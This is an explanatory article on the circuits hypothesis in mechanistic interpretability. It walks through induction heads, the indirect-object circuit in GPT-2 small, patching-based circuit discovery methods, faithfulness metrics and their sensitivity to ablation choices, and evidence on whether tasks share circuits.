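# The circuits hypothesis: are large neural networks built from reusable circuits, and what would that mean for scaling?

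## What does it mean to say that a large network is made of circuits?

The circuits hypothesis is the conjecture that a large neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a collection of smaller sub-networks, called circuits, that have each learned a particular job. One circuit might continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text, and another might name a year later than 1973. Many circuits supposedly serve several tasks and also appear in networks of other sizes. The idea grew out of work on image recognition around 2020 and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs. It offers a simple explanation for why scaling up networks improves them, which is that bigger networks have room for more circuits.

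### Parameters, loss and the transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion of them. Such a model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Its loss on one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if p is 1/2 and about 4.6 if p is 1/100. A model's loss usually means the average of these losses over a large body of text.

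Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For every parameter, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of text. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. Nobody assigns a job to any part of the network. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers therefore have to find out whether a trained network has parts with jobs at all.

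Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and this vector starts a running total at that token's position in the text. The running total is the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it, layer after layer. An attention head scores the current and earlier positions, gathers information from them in proportion to the scores, and adds the result to the stream at the current position; *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out these steps in detail. An MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") takes its input from the current position only, transforms it, and adds the result back. If A(k) and M(k) stand for what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer k contribute, the stream after layer ℓ is

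h(ℓ) = h(0) + [A(1) + M(1)] + [A(2) + M(2)] + … + [A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)]

where h(0) is the vector the token started with. (The formula leaves out some rescaling between steps.) After the last layer, a final operation converts the total into next-token probabilities.

The sum makes it possible to think of a transformer as containing circuits. Because each component's contribution is a separate term, a researcher can remove or replace one term and see how the prediction changes. And because the stream persists, components far apart can work together. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the simplest case, in which a head in the first layer adds output to the stream ("writes") and a head in the second layer takes it as input ("reads"). Induction heads, the best-known circuit in language models, depend on a link of this kind. Attention heads mostly move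 information between positions, while MLP blocks often transform features and retrieve facts, according to Barez and colleagues.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The vocabulary of circuits comes from research on image networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. Each neuron in InceptionV1 computes a weighted sum of the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, then outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. In the paper, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and sometimes to a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

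One neuron in a fairly late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Its inputs include window detectors and wheel detectors from the layer before. The connecting weights depend on position, so windows count in favour of a car at the top of the image patch the neuron covers, and wheels count at the bottom. A person who knows what the input neurons detect can tell from the weights that the neuron responds to windows above wheels.

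In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than giving it a dedicated neuron. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them. This is possible because an n-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, though only n that are exactly so. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same spot in a photograph, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

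Superposition makes it hard to interpret a network neuron by neuron. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that people can study and understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The researchers deliberately worded these claims strongly, and cited the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the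 third was badly wrong.

The evidence in "Zoom In" is stronger for curve detectors than for universality. The paper gives seven arguments for curve detectors, including a reconstruction with hand-set weights that closely imitated the original neurons. It describes its evidence for universality as anecdotal, since it had found only curve detectors and one other simple kind of feature in several vision networks of different design. Those findings are little evidence about complicated features and no evidence about language.

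Research on language models has mostly worked with larger units. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a circuit as, typically, the path through a model's attention heads and MLP blocks that computes some behaviour. This is a real shift from *Zoom In*, because attention heads are parts of the architecture, not features. One head may take part in several unrelated computations, just as one neuron may respond to both cats and cars, in which case a circuit made of whole heads will include some computation unrelated to the task. Definitions of "feature" have also loosened. Barez and colleagues count any structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They warn that finding one such structure, such as a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, does not show that it is the only one.

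### Four claims in one hypothesis

*Zoom In* dealt with small pieces of vision networks. To say that a whole large language model is made of reusable circuits is to say a good deal more, and the statement packs together four claims:

1. A small part of the network carries out any given behaviour.
2. The parts are modular, and different tasks share them.
3. The same parts recur in networks of other sizes.
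4. Making a network larger mainly adds more parts.

Any of these claims could be false while others are true. For example, each behaviour in a network might depend on only a few attention heads, while the next larger network solves the same task by a different method. So it helps to ask what observation would count against each claim.

Researchers have most directly tested the claim that a small part of a network performs a given task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, derived three requirements from it. The circuit running alone should do as well as the full model, the model without the circuit should keep no information relevant to the task, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. They applied strict statistical tests of these requirements to six circuits from the literature. The two circuits that people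 had built into a model by hand passed every test. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers, none matched the full model's performance closely enough, and only one, an induction circuit, passed the other two tests. Still, these four were far from random collections of parts. The result suggests that the claim holds only to a degree in real models, and that the known circuits are approximations that better methods could refine.

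A failed test does not necessarily count against the claim, though. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) distinguishes two ways a circuit can fall short. A circuit is necessary but not sufficient if it performs one indispensable step of a task. It is sufficient but not necessary if it performs the whole task but another part of the network can do so too, in which case removing it may do no visible damage. Stronger evidence against the claim would be a behaviour for which no small set of components comes close to the full model's performance.

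Modularity requires more than small parts: one must also be able to understand, remove or reuse those parts largely independently. In models of up to a billion parameters, the bigram study found small subnetworks that reproduce the models' bigram predictions, which are guesses of the next token from the current token alone. Removing these subnetworks drastically worsened the models' language modelling in general, so a small part can carry a well-defined behaviour and still be far from a detachable module.

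Modularity and sharing are also in tension, because the more tasks share a part, the fewer tasks one can switch off without harming others. This need not refute modularity, since a shared part might resemble a routine in a software library, whose removal breaks the programs that call it and no others. It would count against modularity if removing the circuit for one task hurt tasks that don't use it about as much as the task it serves. Superposition gives a reason to expect some harm to tasks that don't use the circuit. For example, deleting the dog neurons in InceptionV1 would also remove part of the car feature. The claim that tasks share circuits would fail if the circuits for related tasks overlapped no more than randomly chosen circuits of the same size.

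Evidence against circuits recurring across model sizes would be a task that small and large models both perform, but by different algorithms. It is hard to decide what counts as the same circuit. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same images while being different features, so a correlation between features in two networks is weak evidence that they are the same. They wanted to see matching features over several layers, with the same structure of weights between them. They also thought that circuits research could continue if universality failed, but that researchers would have to pick out a few important models and study each from scratch.

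The claim that scale mainly adds parts is the boldest of the four and has the least direct evidence. It would be weakened if larger networks turned out to have much the same parts as smaller ones, only more accurate. Yizhou Liu argues for something close to this in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*. Liu thinks the features in a language model are more like mixed gases in a bottle, all present from the start under compression, than like bricks in a basket, where a bigger basket holds more. On this view, superposition lets even a narrow network represent all the features it needs, and added width reduces the interference between them. A network could then grow without needing new circuits.

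### Two senses of "ensemble"

People who favor the circuits view sometimes call a large network an ensemble of smaller ones, but "ensemble" can mean two different things. It can mean a set of specialists, each with its own job, as in the circuits hypothesis. In statistics, it normally means a set of models that all attempt the same job, so that averaging their answers cancels some of their errors. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, mixes the two meanings. It describes a big model as containing countless sub-models that "all average out", and shortly afterwards credits GPT-3's sub-models with everything from poetry to arithmetic.

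If n sub-networks each approximate the right answer with a mean squared error of e², and their errors are independent and average to zero, then the average of their outputs has a mean squared error of e²/n. Ten copies therefore have a tenth of the error of one, and deleting one of the ten raises the error by only about 11 per cent. Deleting a specialist, by contrast, removes one ability and leaves the rest intact. If the copies share a bias, averaging cannot remove it, so the error levels off above zero as copies are added.

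Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, found a pattern of this kind in networks with one hidden layer trained to compute the square of a number. They trained a thousand networks at each width. With one common type of neuron, the error fell in proportion to 1/width throughout. They also tested whether a wide network does anything that two networks of half its width could not do together. A network with two neurons did far better than a pair of one-neuron networks, but by a width of 20 the advantage had almost disappeared. The second comparison relies on their theory of averaging, which they now call questionable in a note on the paper, though they stand by the measurements. The task was also a toy problem with only one job to do, so there were no separate jobs for different parts of the network to specialize in.

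Evidence from language models is harder to reconcile with the idea that larger networks gain new parts. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns the vector in the residual stream. In a model with 410 million parameters from the open Pythia family, the middle layers turned it by small and similar angles for 99.6 per cent of tokens. In deeper models the angles were smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If deeper networks used their extra layers for new kinds of step, we would instead expect the early layers to stay similar as depth increased, with additional stages after them.

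The proposed explanation is that the layers average out one another's errors. Each of ℓ layers contributes an error of about 1/ℓ. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number, giving a combined error of about 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss depends on the square of that error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should fall as 1/ℓ. A fit to about 200 training runs from the Chinchilla scaling experiments gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, consistent with the predicted value of 1.

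Liu and colleagues accept that some other mechanism could produce the same numbers, and that what an individual layer does can't be determined from the angles. In a larger Pythia model, they traced how the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" leads to "Seattle", and found an earlier group of layers that retrieves what the model has stored about the Space Needle and a later group that extracts the city. They suggest that groups of layers have different jobs, and that averaging happens within each group. Both senses of "ensemble" would then be true of the same network. But adding layers would mostly enlarge the existing groups, which counts against the claim that scale mainly adds parts, at least for this kind of scaling.

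### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

A scaling law is a regular relation, usually a power law, between a model's loss and its parameters, data or compute. The Chinchilla study's version contains a term A/N^0.34, where N is the number of parameters and A is a constant. A tenfold increase in N therefore cuts that part of the loss by slightly more than half. An emergent ability is nearly absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

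GPT-3 made the smooth fall in loss look hard to reconcile with sudden gains in ability. Its loss was about where the trend from much smaller models had put it. Yet, as *The Scaling Hypothesis* stressed at the time, it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 had not learned to do, and nothing in the loss curve marked the change. Researchers still dispute how many such jumps are real and how many come from the way people score the tests. Either way, the smooth loss curve is a puzzle for the circuits hypothesis, because if a network gains abilities by acquiring whole circuits, one might expect the loss to fall in steps.

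The physicist and interpretability researcher Eric Michaud recalls in a January 2026 essay that Olah said in 2022 he would like to see a more circuit-based theory of scaling. Michaud later helped write one in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes that networks learn in indivisible pieces, called quanta, starting with those that are useful most often, and that the smooth scaling curve is the sum of many small steps.

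## How is a circuit found, and what shows that it does the work?

A theory of scaling built on circuits needs circuits that people can identify and check. Two well-studied examples are the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, and a circuit in GPT-2 small that predicts the right name to end a sentence. The induction circuit is simpler, and the name circuit includes it.

### The induction circuit

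An induction head helps a model repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Shi and colleagues give the example "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which should continue with "ley". Suppose for simplicity that this text splits into six tokens: Vernon (1), Durs (2), ley (3), and (4), Petunia (5), Durs (6).

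The mechanism depends on how an attention head scores positions. The head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The score is the dot product of the two, so it is high when query and key match. The head gathers a third vector, the value, from each position.

At position 6 the model has to find position 3, which holds the continuation. But the stream at position 3 starts out with information only about "ley", so nothing in it matches "Durs". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies information about that token into the current stream. The stream at position 3 then represents both "ley" and the fact that "Durs" came before it.

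The induction head is in a later layer. Its query at position 6 represents "Durs", and its key at each position represents the previous token. The key at position 3 matches the query, so the head attends there. It copies "ley" into the stream at position 6, which makes "ley" a more likely next token. One layer of attention could not do this, because the previous-token head has to write to position 3 before the induction head computes its key there.

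Elhage and colleagues discovered this pair of heads in 2021 in a transformer with two layers of attention and no MLP blocks. According to Barez and colleagues, the pair is enough to produce the behaviour in that small model, while larger models use more complicated versions of the same idea. Induction heads form abruptly during training. They do not depend on the meaning of the text, so researchers can test for them with a random string of tokens repeated twice. An induction head should attend to the token after the earlier copy of the current one and raise that token's score.

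### Choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a larger circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A person could do this by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice, and giving the one that remains.

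GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues measured its performance by the difference between the two names' logits, the model's raw scores for tokens before conversion to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

The computation starts at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write the first one's position into the stream. Induction heads produce a similar result by attending from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". They can do this because a previous-token head has already copied information about the first "John" onto "went". Ordinarily this would make "went" a more likely next word, but later heads in this circuit use the output as a sign that "John" is a repeat and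 as a pointer to where it first occurred.

Four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") then attend from the final word, "to", back to the second "John", and bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the three name-mover heads. Name movers attend to earlier names and copy whichever name they attend to. The information about the repeat lowers their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Wang and colleagues also checked that the name movers copy names in general. When they fed a name through each head's copying weights, the name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

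Two other classes of head were less expected. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong. Backup name movers do little of the copying until the regular ones are disabled. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because eight other heads compensated. The researchers guess that this backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

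The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues used it to predict that if the model works by detecting repeats, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Inserting a sentence about John instead had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

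### Activation patching

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a form of activation patching. The basic experiment replaces a component's output with the output it would have had on a different prompt. For the sentence about Mary and John, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the original ("clean") prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
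2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt, which is the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the output of every component at every position.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one head's output with the saved one. The later layers compute their outputs from the altered stream.
4. Record how far the logit difference falls. Repeat for the other heads, and average over many prompts.

A large fall means that the head's output depended on the names in a way that affected the answer. What the experiment can detect depends on the corrupted prompt. A name should come next in both prompts, so patching does not disturb whatever makes the model predict a name. Similarly, for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", Shi and colleagues change 1973 to 1901. The patched activations still represent a year, but they no longer rule out the years before 1973.

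Patching a head's whole output changes the input of every later component. Path patching changes the head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits. Wang and colleagues used this method to find that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the answer. They then looked for the heads that affected those heads' queries, and continued in this way back towards the input.

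The same method can show what kind of information a head passes on. Wang and colleagues patched the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name was in a different position. The logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the name but kept its position, it fell by less than 8 per cent of that drop. So these heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" and hardly anything about the name itself.

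### Estimating every connection at once

Searching a model for circuits by hand is slow. A 2023 method called ACDC automates the search by patching connections, or edges, one at a time, starting from the output, and discarding those whose effect falls below a threshold. This is still slow, because each test needs a separate run of the model and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. There are so many because each component can receive the output of every earlier one, and each attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values.

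Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects instead. Let M be the measure of performance, such as the logit difference, and let h(e) be the vector that passes along edge e. The estimated effect of patching the edge is

s(e) ≈ [h(e, clean) − h(e, corrupted)] · ∂M/∂h(e)

This is the change along the edge times the rate at which M responds to it. Two forward passes, one for each prompt, provide all the differences, and one backward pass, the operation that training uses to compute gradients, provides all the derivatives. EAP therefore needs three passes for a pair of prompts, however many edges there are.

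EAP can be inaccurate because a derivative describes the effect of a small change, and patching often makes a large one. Suppose M rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 2, and is flat after that. If the activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers M by 2. But the slope at 4 is zero, so EAP would give the edge a score of zero.

Integrated gradients fix this example by averaging the slope over the whole way from 0 to 4. The slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 1/2, and 4 × 1/2 gives the right answer of 2. Hanna and colleagues applied the idea to edges in 2024 under the name EAP-IG. Where x stands for the vectors of the input tokens, the estimate is

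s(e) ≈ [h(e, clean) − h(e, corrupted)] · (1/m) × Σ ∂M/∂h(e), with the derivative taken at x(k) = x(corrupted) + (k/m) × [x(clean) − x(corrupted)]

and with the sum running over k = 1, …, m. The number of steps, m, can be small. The cost grows with m but still not with the number of edges, which is why the method remains far cheaper than patching each edge. It is still an approximation, partly because it moves the input in equal steps, and the activation on a given edge need not follow in equal steps.

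Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, find circuits without patching. They record a model's activations on many inputs and fit a sparse linear regression that predicts later components from earlier ones. On 16 synthetic test cases and the indirect-object task, this recovered the reference circuits about as accurately as EAP and EAP-IG with a fraction of the computation. But one activation can predict another without influencing the answer, and Yin and colleagues note that, unlike some slower methods, theirs does not optimise faithfulness directly. A circuit found this way, like one found by EAP, still needs testing by intervention.

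### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks doesn't show what each head or block computes. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, whose nodes are learned features. Barez and colleagues describe the method.

The researchers first build a replacement model by training a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the MLP blocks, leaving the attention heads unchanged. The transcoder has a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature responds to the input of the MLP block in its own layer and can add to the output of that block and of every later one. Because each feature is active only occasionally, people can usually describe it by looking at the text that activates it.

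For a given prompt, the graph connects the active features by their direct influence on each other. The influence of a source feature s on a later feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × Σ [v(t) · J(ℓ) w(s, ℓ)]

where a(s) is how active the source is, w(s, ℓ) is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and v(t) is the direction the target responds to. J(ℓ) is a matrix describing how a change at layer ℓ reaches the target's input through the residual stream and the attention heads. The sum runs over the layers from the source up to the one before the target. To isolate direct influences, the researchers hold the attention scores fixed at the values they had on that prompt. No corrupted prompt is needed.

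The transcoder only approximates the MLP blocks, so part of what they compute is missing from the features. Because the attention scores are fixed, the graph can show what information passed through a head but not why the head attended where it did. In the sentence about Mary and John, that would leave out the most interesting step, in which the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. Each graph also describes only a single prompt, and often has so many nodes that researchers must prune or cluster them to understand it.

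### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Components can affect the answer without forming a circuit that can produce it. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging whether they form one. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) the average logit difference of the circuit C when everything outside it is ablated.

A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). To run their circuit alone, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. F(C) was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the performance.

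If a model has two circuits for the same task, a researcher can find one that is faithful, miss the other, and so be wrong about how the model works. The completeness criterion is meant to rule this out. It requires F(C∖K) to stay close to F(M∖K) for every set K of components in the circuit C, where M is the model and the backslash means "without". If K is the entire circuit the researcher found, C∖K can do nothing, while M∖K still does the task with the other circuit. The gap between the two values of F shows that the researcher missed something.

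A circuit is minimal if it has no superfluous parts. If the model has backups, removing a component that is in use may change nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore required only that, for each component v, removing v makes a difference after some set of components K has already been removed.

The indirect-object circuit did well on minimality, as each head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value in at least one such test. It did less well on completeness. The circuit and the model differed only slightly when K was chosen at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst K, they found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09. That is nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56, so the explanation was missing something substantial.

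"Interpretability in the Wild" also reports a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. On its own, this circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, but it was easier to show that it was incomplete. A researcher who compared the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have chosen the worse explanation.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

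Shi and colleagues turned similar criteria into the three tests mentioned earlier. Each starts from a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit, and the circuit fails if the data reject it at the 5 per cent level:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the full model as the other way round. The probability must be within 0.1 of one half.
- **Independence:** when the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's score on an example is statistically independent of the full model's score.
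- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit changes its score by more than removing an irrelevant edge does, in over 90 per cent of comparisons. To obtain irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit.

The two hand-built circuits came from models that people had compiled from short programs, so the right answer was known.

| Circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
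|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Hand-built | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Computing the proportion of x's | Hand-built | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small trained model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Next variable name in a Python docstring | Small trained model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year ("greater-than") | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

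The two circuits that failed every test are the only two from the largest model in the group. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because a circuit passes whenever the test fails to detect a flaw. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss one.

Some of the flaws look fixable. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the greater-than circuit and about 20 per cent from the indirect-object circuit without making either much less faithful. Both circuits were also significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. Random circuits of that size usually leave out something the task needs, so the original researchers had evidently located edges that matter.

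Removing circuits gave more confusing results. For both of these tasks, patching the entire model with activations from corrupted prompts did less damage than patching the circuit alone. The anomaly disappeared when Shi and colleagues set the activations to zero instead. They concluded that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage done by removing it.

### The choice of ablation

That anomaly is one example of a wider problem. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that a researcher makes when ablating part of a transformer, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what to replace their activations with, and whether to replace them at every position in the text. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same choices.

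These choices can change how well a circuit scores. Wang and colleagues got 87 per cent by ablating whole heads at the positions outside their circuit, using averages as replacements. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, still distinguishing between positions, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, which means the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages, or ablated at every position. Some combinations produced scores below zero, where the circuit favoured the wrong name.

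An average can also hide large differences between prompts. With the ablation method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Such extreme scores are possible because the score is divided by the full model's logit difference, which can be close to zero. A circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others may match the model on average but be a poor account of what it does on any one prompt.

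Sometimes no single ablation method is the right choice, as Miller and colleagues showed with the hand-built model that computes the proportion of x's. One of its edges carries information about each token's position, which the model needs but which is the same for every input of a given length. The edge counts as part of the circuit if ablation means setting its activation to zero, which destroys the information, but not if it means replacing the activation with one from another input, which changes nothing. Earlier work had searched for the circuit by replacing activations, but checked the results against a circuit defined by setting them to zero. When Miller and colleagues used replacement for both, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

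The same applies to the Mary and John example. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model predict a name at all, while mean ablation tests for one that picks the right name, given that the model will predict a name. Both circuits are reasonable to look for, but they are different circuits for different tasks.

One response has been to standardise the measurements. MIB, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, sets common tasks for circuit-discovery methods and compares the circuits they find by faithfulness. A common version of the score, which later work has taken over from it, is

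f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model. This makes methods easier to compare, but the right choice of ablation still depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

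A high score also does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran EAP-IG on an equal mixture of two tasks that the eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles differently. In one task the model adds two numbers, and in the other it recalls which object is in which box. The circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. Yet the single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as well as the specialised circuits did on their own tasks. A researcher who saw only those last two scores might think that the model had one mechanism for both tasks.

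A circuit may also fail to transfer between versions of the same task. Rai and colleagues made variants of each task, for instance by changing the sentence structure, and tested whether the circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In another model, a circuit found on prompts about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such prompts, but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which edges matter for each one, then looking for a separate circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which still need testing.

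### How small is the part?

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that a small part of the network carries out a given behaviour. For several narrow tasks, researchers have found a small set of heads or edges that reproduces most of the model's performance when the rest is ablated in a particular way. This isn't limited to tiny models. The circuit that scored 0.92 on addition in Llama used only 5 per cent of the edges. But the circuits are usually incomplete. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

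How small a circuit is also depends on which components are counted. Wang and colleagues' circuit makes up 1.1 per cent of GPT-2 small's attention heads, counting each head separately at each position in the text. That figure excludes the MLP blocks, which they left running. Knocking out any one MLP block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later blocks together made the model unable to do the task.

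Counting edges can be misleading too. Five per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small is about 1,600, or roughly ten for each of its 156 heads and MLP blocks. A circuit of that size could include every component in the model. It would be sparse, because most connections don't matter for the task, but it wouldn't be confined to one part of the network.

Mean ablation and well-matched corrupted prompts make a circuit look smaller still, because they preserve everything the prompts have in common. For example, the model's general knowledge of grammar stays available but isn't counted in the circuit's size. These methods are sensible for studying how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but poor for estimating how much of the network is needed to complete the sentence.

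Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it has a simple algorithm that a person can state in advance. Most of the other circuits in these studies also perform short, well-defined tasks with a single right answer, so we can't infer much from the size of these circuits about how much of a network is needed to follow an argument over several pages.

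## Are circuits separate modules, and do different tasks share them?

A circuit that can do a task on its own may also contribute to other tasks in the full network. So a network can reuse parts without being modular, because removing the parts that one task needs may also break unrelated tasks.

Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b. Task A is to report a, and task B is to report b. The network has two hidden neurons,

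h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b

and it answers task A with (h₁ + h₂)/2 and task B with (h₁ − h₂)/2. If a is 3 and b is 1, the neurons have the values 4 and 2, and the answers are 3 and 1, as they should be. Setting the second neuron to zero turns both answers into 2. Setting the first one to zero instead turns them into 1 and −1. The two tasks have exactly the same circuit, yet nobody can disable one of them by deleting a neuron and leave the other working.

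The tasks in this example share neurons but no step of the computation. In contrast, a head that detects repeated words can serve two tasks that both need to detect them. A count of shared parts is high in both cases, so to establish reuse, researchers also have to show what the shared parts do.

### The same heads for names and colours

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared the indirect-object task with one about coloured objects. After a solved example, a typical prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small did poorly on the coloured-objects task. Even GPT-2 Medium was right only 49.6 per cent of the time, although it always named one of the three listed colours.

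The two circuits contain 32 attention heads between them and share 25, or 78 per cent. In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that a word has occurred before, and mover heads copy a word to the output. The circuits differ mainly in how the mover heads find the right word. In the name task, three inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, while in the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right colour by passing on which object the question is about. When the researchers stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, roughly the rate expected from guessing among three colours.

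The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they didn't help because they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads, along with a negative mover head, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes.

This repair tested whether the later heads would respond to an inhibition signal as they do in the name task. They did. The movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent. Changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1 per cent, but that is weaker evidence of a shared circuit, because this head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The researchers had to know the right answer to make the repair, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium could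 have solved the task unaided.

Other tasks overlapped much less. The circuit for naming a later year shared four of its 18 components with the colour circuit and three with the name circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its 16 components with both. Merullo and colleagues had picked the colour task because its strategy looked similar to that of the name task, so 78 per cent is probably higher than the overlap between most pairs of tasks. They also left the MLP blocks running while they traced the name and colour circuits, so the figure covers attention heads only.

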